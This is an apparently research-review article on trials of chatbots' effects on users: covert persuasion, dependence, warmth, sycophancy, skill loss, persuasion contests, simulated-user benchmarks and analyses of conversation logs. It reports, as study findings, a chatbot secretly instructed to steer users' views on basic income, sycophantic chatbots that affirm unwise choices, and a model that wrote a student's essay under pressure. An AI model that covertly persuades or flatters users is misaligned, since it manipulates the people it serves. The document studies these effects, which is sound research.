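|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argues against the person's view of basic income when the topic fits | Unrelated topic |
| Ordinary chatbot | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argues at length against the person's view of basic income |

The covert chatbot's instructions allowed it to bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and at most once per conversation. It had to make its case in a sentence or two.

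The covert chatbot had an effect of 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.07), about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot. The covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

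The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up. The seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none differed reliably from zero. The effect may have grown too slowly for these surveys to detect, but eight weeks of small nudges had far less effect than one open conversation.

### Exposure and effect per exposure

A chatbot's effect on opinion in ordinary use depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them:

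$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people exposed} \times \text{effect on each exposed person}$$

Contests between AI and expert persuaders, like most laboratory studies, measure only how well persuasion works once a conversation has begun. Velez and colleagues could also estimate how often people heard the argument. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about two of them, or 3.4%. In that group, 60% of people had at least one such conversation, but the chatbot did not always argue its assigned side, and being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard that side by only 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect across the whole group, 0.034 SD, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on each person who heard the argument.

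The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective as the covert chatbot, because it reached about twice as many people and shifted each person's views about five times as much. Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations occur in ordinary use, but by their own estimates the weaker effect of each exposure explained more of the difference.

This weakness has several likely causes. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone might have heard the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD. This suggests that some of the effect had faded for everyone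 else, although people who discussed the economy that day may differ from those who didn't.

An earlier experiment on the same platform supports the idea that a slanted chatbot can persuade people who spend a whole conversation on its topic. In the third week, before the main trial began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later.

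The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up for each person. The third of people with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further. This does not show that repetition is useless, because people who often discuss money and work may also have firmer views on basic income.

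Basic income was also a favourable topic for the experiment because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A company trying to change opinions on abortion in the same way would have far fewer opportunities.

Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home page. Exposure almost doubled in the remaining three weeks. They estimate that reaching the same level without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks. Everyone got the new features, so the comparison between groups stayed fair, but ordinary use without such prompts would probably produce a smaller effect.

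A company could make its chatbot raise the topic more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. They did not send detectably fewer messages during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to keep talking.

It is unknown how long either effect lasts. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the trial, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, the effect of the open conversation was not measured again either. It may have faded a great deal, as the effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did.

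### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* examined whether a chatbot that corrects people's views of particular news items also makes them better at judging new ones. Every participant used the AI, so the study was not a randomized trial. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and afterward judged new items alone.

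People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The researchers interpret this decline as a sign that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The scores from the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. By the last session, these scores had fallen by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval for the change −15.3 to 1.7). There is no sign of learning, but the fall could be due to chance.

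The study had no group that did the same task and never used the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the AI caused either fall. People may have tired of the task, or the items in later sessions may have been harder to judge. The conclusion that people learned nothing also depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. If accuracy would have fallen by 12 points, a fall of 7 would mean that the chatbot had helped. The study was also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67 in the analysis.

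The study is more useful as a source of design ideas. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to judge fake items slightly less accurately during the conversation but more accurately on their own afterwards. The researchers compared about twenty conversational strategies, so one or two such correlations would probably appear by chance. Still, a team could easily test this one by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that argues for the answer.

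### Voice, text and personal conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of loneliness and dependence. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, making nine groups.

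Across the nine groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, though the differences were small. People who used either voice ended up less emotionally dependent than those who used text, by about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent.

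However, the analysis adjusts for how long people talked each day, which weakens the benefit of random assignment because the type of chatbot affected how long they talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who talked equally long therefore means comparing a fairly keen text user with a fairly typical voice user, and keen users may be more prone to dependence. The adjusted results are also a poor guide to the total effect of adding a voice, since part of that effect may come from people talking longer.

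Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but this is a correlation. Longer chatbot use may make people lonely, or lonely people may choose to use chatbots for longer. The trial could have tested this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, but everyone had the same five-minute minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes, so most people did little more than the researchers asked.

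The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the starting level would have included any attachment people formed in their first few days.

### Warm and cold chatbots

In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship. They used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal calculations, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of these versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

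The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference with warm versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | 6.0 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot (0–100) | 2.7 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 points higher |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious (0–100) | 4.9 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD) |
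| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 SD better (−0.02 to 0.10), which could be chance |

The chatbots' warmth made people more attached without noticeably improving or harming their health. The intervals for health are narrow, so the absence of an effect is fairly convincing, at least over four weeks. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest version was less appealing.

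The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse at the end. But the reliance score combines wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice. Acting on useful advice is not dependence, and people probably get more advice they can act on from talking about their own lives than from debating government policy.

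The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending, which suggests that the measure captures some attachment, though it may also capture politeness. The warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

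In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with the same chatbots and were surveyed about a month later. Warm versions had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship or on belief in AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated conversations. This is plausible, but one conversation might have had an effect that faded before the survey. These outcomes were measured during the last session of the four-week trial, but after a month without the chatbot in the single-session trial. To tell whether repetition or fading explains the different results, the researchers would need to survey the four-week group again after a month without the chatbot.

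### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophantic AI, which readily affirms whatever the user thinks, affects people's relationships. In the longest of the paper's five main studies, the researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as by ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

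People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). They spent no less time with others, and there was no detectable effect on how well they felt other people understood them or on their willingness to accept that they might be wrong.

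Satisfaction was lower among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, for example by helping people see a friend's side of an argument. They had also labelled satisfaction an exploratory outcome before the study began, so this result needs replication more than the change in where people seek advice does.

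Given a choice, people may prefer a sycophantic chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best. A design team that revised its assistant to match users' preferences could therefore make it more sycophantic in each cycle without noticing any effect on users' relationships.

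### Two weeks without AI

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to testing whether having an assistant matters at all. The researchers recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. They hoped that having both groups give up assistants would make the groups' expectations and dropout rates more alike.

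| Outcome during the two weeks | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| In-person interaction | 0.18 SD higher |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.14 SD higher, which could be chance |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No detectable difference |
| Time spent working | No detectable difference |

Two weeks after the experiment ended, loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the group that had abstained for longer. This group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been detectable when the abstinence ended.

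Zhao and colleagues suggest that people turn to others when they cannot ask an assistant. Some participants described getting recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues, but only 7.7% of written answers mentioned asking people for something the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. In 42% of answers, participants reported little or no change in their social lives. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations, so several small changes may have contributed.

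The main weakness is unequal dropout. In the two-week group, 86% completed the survey at the end of the experiment, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, because abstaining earned an $80 bonus in the two-week group and $5.71 in the other. Suppose loneliness had fallen by 0.4 SD more among the 26% who left the one-day group than among those who stayed, while the people who left the two-week group were typical of it. Comparing only those who stayed would then show a gap of about 0.10 SD (0.26 × 0.4) due to dropout alone, as large as the reported effect. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for recorded differences between those who stayed and those who left, but there may be other differences they did not record.

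The measures are also self-reported, and people knew how long they had gone without AI. Someone who has made an effort to stop for two weeks may want to believe that it helped. If this were the whole explanation, their emotional state and general well-being would probably have improved too, and they didn't. Still, an independent record of social contact would be stronger evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* shows that impressions and test results can differ. In its experiment, 27% of participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them, while average unassisted scores did not improve.

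The trial included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which may have biased the result in either direction. Some who wanted more money may have been using AI in place of other people, and stopping could have reduced their loneliness by more than 0.10 SD. Others may have relied on AI for comfort and would have felt lonelier without it. Among participants, there was no sign that two weeks without AI caused distress on average, which is some evidence against widespread emotional dependence among people willing to stop.

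### Removing an assistant and introducing one

Taking an assistant away from established users measures a different effect from giving one to new users. Suppose someone would score 40 on a loneliness scale, where higher means lonelier, if they had never used an assistant, but scores 46 after using one for a year. Friendships that weakened during that year would not recover in two weeks, so removing the assistant for that long might lower the score only to 45. A removal experiment would then find an effect of 1 point, even though the year of use added 6.

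A removal experiment can also overestimate the assistant's effect. Someone who has just given up AI might make an extra effort to ask friends for help, and score 38 for a while. The measured effect would then be 8 points, more than the assistant had caused.

A trial with new users includes their early enthusiasm and mistakes, and it ends before they have built routines around the assistant. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, which would fit an effect that grows as AI becomes part of daily life. But the researchers did not randomly assign when people joined ChatGPT, and early users may differ in other ways. The amount of time people spent with AI each day made no detectable difference.

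Trials with entirely new users are already hard to run. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite as research on new adopters, 47% of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. For them, the trial added a few assigned minutes to an existing habit. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group not assigned a chatbot had no task between surveys, so some of them probably kept using their own chatbots.

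Taking the assistant away from some randomly chosen offices at the benefits agency for two weeks would be a good test of dependence. It would not show whether nine months of use had weakened caseworkers' skills, since every office would have used the assistant for that long.

### Weeks of evidence about months of use

The longest period of assigned use in these trials was eight weeks, and participants often had little contact with the assistant.

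| Trial | Length | Amount of use | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | About 65 conversations each in the covert group | Cancelled |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | About 2.5 hours in total | None reported |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Roughly 2 to 3 hours in total | None reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 12 conversations | None reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks of abstinence | At least 15 minutes a day beforehand | 2 weeks later |

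Someone who met Zhao and colleagues' minimum of 15 minutes a day would reach 2.5 hours in ten days. A four-week trial with five minutes of conversation a day totals about 2.3 hours, so it may be better evidence about light use, or about the first two weeks of ordinary use, than about a typical month.

Researchers also cannot safely extend the trends beyond the trial period. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, which would add about 50 points over six months if it continued. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a response to the trial ending rather than steadily growing attachment.

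Longer trials are possible but uncommon. Mitchell and colleagues review a controlled 12-week study of intimacy and self-disclosure with a chatbot. Surveying people again several months after a short trial would be cheaper than running a longer one. It would show whether the effects of a few weeks of use last, but not what happens to people who keep using an assistant for all of those months.

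## Laboratory experiments and simulated users

Laboratory experiments are shorter still, but they let researchers give everyone the same problems and keep the model from changing partway through. Researchers also decide when to take the assistant away, so they can test everyone without it minutes later.

This control makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, but the result can depend on the researchers' choices. Three experiments on skill from 2026 differed in these choices, and their results seem to conflict.

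### Fractions with the answers on hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The group that had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

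Some of this gap may come from a flaw the researchers point out. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could reach three by copying. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, which probably left more weak solvers in the assistant group.

The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in scores fell to 6 points (71% compared with 77%, or 0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points and skipping was more common (8% compared with 1%). Scores were lower in all three experiments, but the evidence that people give up more easily is less consistent.

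People with the assistant may have practised less and so learned less, as in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That feeling might wear off within hours, whereas missed practice would still matter the next day. The researchers tested people immediately, so they could not separate the two explanations.

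After the second experiment, people with the assistant reported how they had used it.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for hints does no harm. Those who ignored the assistant worked alone, as the control group did, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems (third row). Ignoring the assistant is unlikely to have improved their scores. They were probably better at mathematics or more determined from the start, even though the short pretest showed no reliable difference between the groups.

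### Puzzles with a price on each hint

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence how much people used an assistant by deducting points each time they used it. They analysed results from 124 people who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using a set of clues. Everyone worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then worked alone again. One group had no help. The others could click a button that revealed the correct position of one object. They earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 or 0.18 points for each click. The "AI" was a simulated tool that was always right and gave no explanations, so the experiment tests partial answers more than conversation with a chatbot.

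All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help would arise by chance about one time in five. The difference was clearer later, when people who had been given cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle and those who had been given no help took 92, with no difference in accuracy.

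The researchers also measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, after adjustment for initial ability, while the number of requests made no detectable difference. But the researchers had assigned the price of help, not the time people spent alone, and people who persist before asking may learn faster for other reasons. A follow-up study could lock the help button for the first minute for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

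### Essays with AI as tutor or ghostwriter

Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI improved unaided performance. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, a model that is now outdated. The other students could use only ordinary sources such as websites.

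Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, when the others averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The essays they wrote without AI that week were also better, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

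Cheating may explain part of the first result. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody appears to have broken the rules on the test a week later, so that test's result, though smaller and less precise, is more trustworthy in this respect.

According to chat logs, 61% of the students who used AI used it as a tutor, mainly to explain things. Another 9% had it do the writing, and most of the rest did both. In the first session, the essays of students who had AI write for them scored 1.50 SD above the control group's. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than the control group's, and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The tutor group scored 0.24 SD above the control group on the test. These comparisons are weak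 evidence, because students chose how to use AI and only about six had it do all the writing.

Better evidence comes from six experiments, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes report that steering people away from finished answers and towards explanation or active study raised later scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. How people use AI therefore seems to affect what they learn, but getting them to use it in ways that look healthier may not improve their learning.

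### Why the results differ

| | Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Wu and colleagues | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tested | Solving fractions | Solving puzzles | Knowledge of a new topic |
| Limit on practice | 11 problems | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Extra reward for correct unaided answers | None | Cash | Lottery tickets |
| Unaided test | Immediately | After a short break | Immediately and a week later |
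| Effect of access to help | 6 points lower | Slower after cheap help, equally accurate | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 |

The difference between the tasks is probably one reason. People get better at fractions by doing them, so an assistant that supplies the answer removes the practice. Someone learning about carbon capture needs facts and explanations, which a chatbot can provide, so they can skip some of the writing without missing much of the content.

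The limits also gave people different reasons to use AI. In the fractions experiment, someone who copied 11 answers could finish early. In the essay experiment, both groups worked for about 33 minutes, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They also knew they would have to show what they had learned, and could win money by doing well. These differences may explain why most people in the fractions experiment used AI to get answers, while most AI users in the essay experiment asked for explanations.

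Caseworkers with a weekly quota of claims to close are in a position more like the first. If an assistant saves them an hour, they will probably use it to close more claims rather than read the rules. The essay experiment may therefore be too optimistic a guide to what would happen at the benefits agency.

### Persuasion against champion debaters

The largest laboratory comparison of how AI and human persuaders change beliefs is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The table compares how much agreement changed after these conversations and after a neutral one.

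| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

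The researchers could also test why the AI did better. It normally replied within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. The researchers think the volume of claims persuades people, whether or not the claims are accurate. This fits the data, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

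A team worried that an assistant influences users' beliefs could try making its replies shorter, although persuasive conversations were rare in the eight-week covert persuasion trial.

### Building and scoring a simulated user

Some laboratory tests have no human participants. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 behaviours that experts or earlier benchmarks had identified as good or bad for users. Language models did most of the testing, and people checked samples.

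For each behaviour, one model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A scenario gives the simulated user a personality, a reason for seeking help, and a hidden aim of making the assistant fail. It also includes "anchors", which are moves the user must make at set points. For example, a learner might ask the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course, then stress in the third message that enrolment is about to close. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the simulated user and adapts the other messages to the assistant's replies. The conversation lasts at most six exchanges.

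Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judges whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation, which in this example means inviting the learner to weigh the options. The assistant passes if a good behaviour is present or a bad one is absent. The combinations of 809 behaviours, three scenarios, two ages and ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

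When outside experts reviewed conversations, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with one another, most of all about whether an assistant had supported a student's learning. Simulating more conversations would make the score for supporting learning more precise, though it would not resolve what that score should measure.

### The assistant's behaviour and the person's outcome

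An assistant that refuses to write a student's essay and offers questions instead passes the test. A real student might respond by thinking harder, or might open another chatbot, as some students who were offered PapyrusAI did. A test with a simulated student cannot show which of these responses is more likely to help, because the simulated student has no skill that could improve or decline.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept this limit, and say that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous or less dependent. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what a system can do from how interacting with it affects the user. It recommends estimating those effects before release with simulated scenarios and expert ratings, but says that only data on real outcomes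 can validate the estimates.

A simulation can check whether a design feature in a conjecture map works as intended. At the benefits agency, simulated caseworkers could try hundreds of ways to make the assistant reveal its decision before they had written a draft. If any attempt succeeded, the team could fix the fault before a real caseworker found it. The team would still need to study real caseworkers to learn whether they would write careful drafts or token ones.

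### Where simulated users go wrong

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too similarly to one another and showed little realistic frustration. Assistants therefore succeeded more often and received more favourable feedback with simulated users than with real people.

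ImpactBench has the opposite bias because its simulated users try to make the assistant fail. The project's experts judged that 71% of the conversations they reviewed put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The failure rates are useful for comparing models under such pressure, but they do not measure how often the same failures happen in ordinary use.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that no benchmark had systematically examined whether simulated users were good stand-ins for real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) explains that simulators that rely on written instructions alone tend to drift away from real behaviour. One remedy is to train them to match how real users write and behave. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes checking simulators more directly, by training assistants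 with different simulated users and then asking real people which assistant they prefer. This is a sensible test of helpfulness, but people can prefer an assistant that flatters them or does their work for them.

Longer simulations would not solve the main problem. A language model playing a caseworker for nine simulated months will not forget the rules on student grants through lack of practice. The researchers could instruct it to make more mistakes as time passes, but the result would then reflect their own assumption about how fast people lose skills.

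Simulation puts nobody at risk, which matters most for tests that would be wrong to run on real people. For example, some ImpactBench tests involve suicide risk, and others check whether an assistant encourages a teenager to keep secrets from their parents.

### Using laboratory results in an iterative study

Laboratory experiments can suggest mechanisms that a team can add to its conjecture map. The puzzle experiment suggests that time spent working alone may matter more than the number of requests for help. The agency could therefore try an assistant that waits a minute before offering help, which would take less of caseworkers' time than having them write a full draft first.

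Short sessions can also screen designs before a cycle begins, provided the team looks for large differences. The agency would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD on skill, as in the second fractions experiment, and it has only 240 caseworkers. But if 60% of people wrote real drafts with one version and 30% with another, about 40 people per version would give the same chance of detecting the difference, and the team could drop the weaker version after an afternoon.

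It should not choose between versions by the quality of assisted work, which in the essay experiment was highest among students who had AI do the writing. Even a screening session should end with a few claims that caseworkers judge without the assistant, and repeating that test a week later would take little effort.

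## Usage records and repeated surveys

Companies that run AI assistants have months of conversations between ordinary people and an assistant they chose to use, a record that no laboratory can collect. The conversations are private and too numerous to read, so the companies use language models to sort them and publish only totals and summaries.

### How a company studies conversations at scale

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere sampled 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values.

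A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential and four conditions that might make it more likely, including vulnerability and dependency. It also wrote short descriptions of the behaviour in these conversations. The researchers grouped similar descriptions automatically and had a model summarize each group without long quotations.

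Publishing results only for groups gives people more protection than deleting their names. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict users' demographic traits from anonymized ChatGPT conversations. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed over time, every published figure combines data from more than 200 users.

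Finally, the researchers compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model discarded just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

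Other studies report weaker agreement. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 249,834 Claude conversations, the model's labels matched human labels only 56% of the time in an initial check. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines a model that sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing. The model identified 78% of the conversations that people had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. Many of those it wrongly included combined something personal with a practical request.

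Some disagreement between a model and human reviewers is unavoidable because reviewers also disagree with each other. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), the model agreed with one human reviewer more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

Errors matter most when researchers are counting something rare. Suppose 5 in 10,000 conversations involve a severe distortion of someone's beliefs, and a model flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In every 10,000 conversations, it would flag four or five real cases and about ten false ones, so the reported rate would be almost three times the true rate.

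### What the largest analyses found

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.1 million conversations to see what people use ChatGPT for. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or about 48 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day.

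According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the study leaves out people under 18, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts. It therefore misses many of the schools and offices where a design-based study might take place.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or using pet names, in more than 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed most of these signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A small number showed some signs in more than half of theirs, and an average across all users would hide this group.

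The researchers followed the heavy users for three months. Signs of emotional use generally declined or stayed level, but increased for a few people. This is weak evidence that emotional use does not grow. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so their use was probably unusually high around then and likely to decline anyway. The trend also excludes people who soon stopped, because it covers only those who were active on at least 14 days, about half the group.

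The same project shows how easily usage records alone can mislead researchers about causes. Most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in their four-week trial and found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

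*Who's in Charge?* found that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures describe what could happen to people. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone regretted an action appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because a person who sends a message drafted by Claude and later regrets it has little reason to come back and say so.

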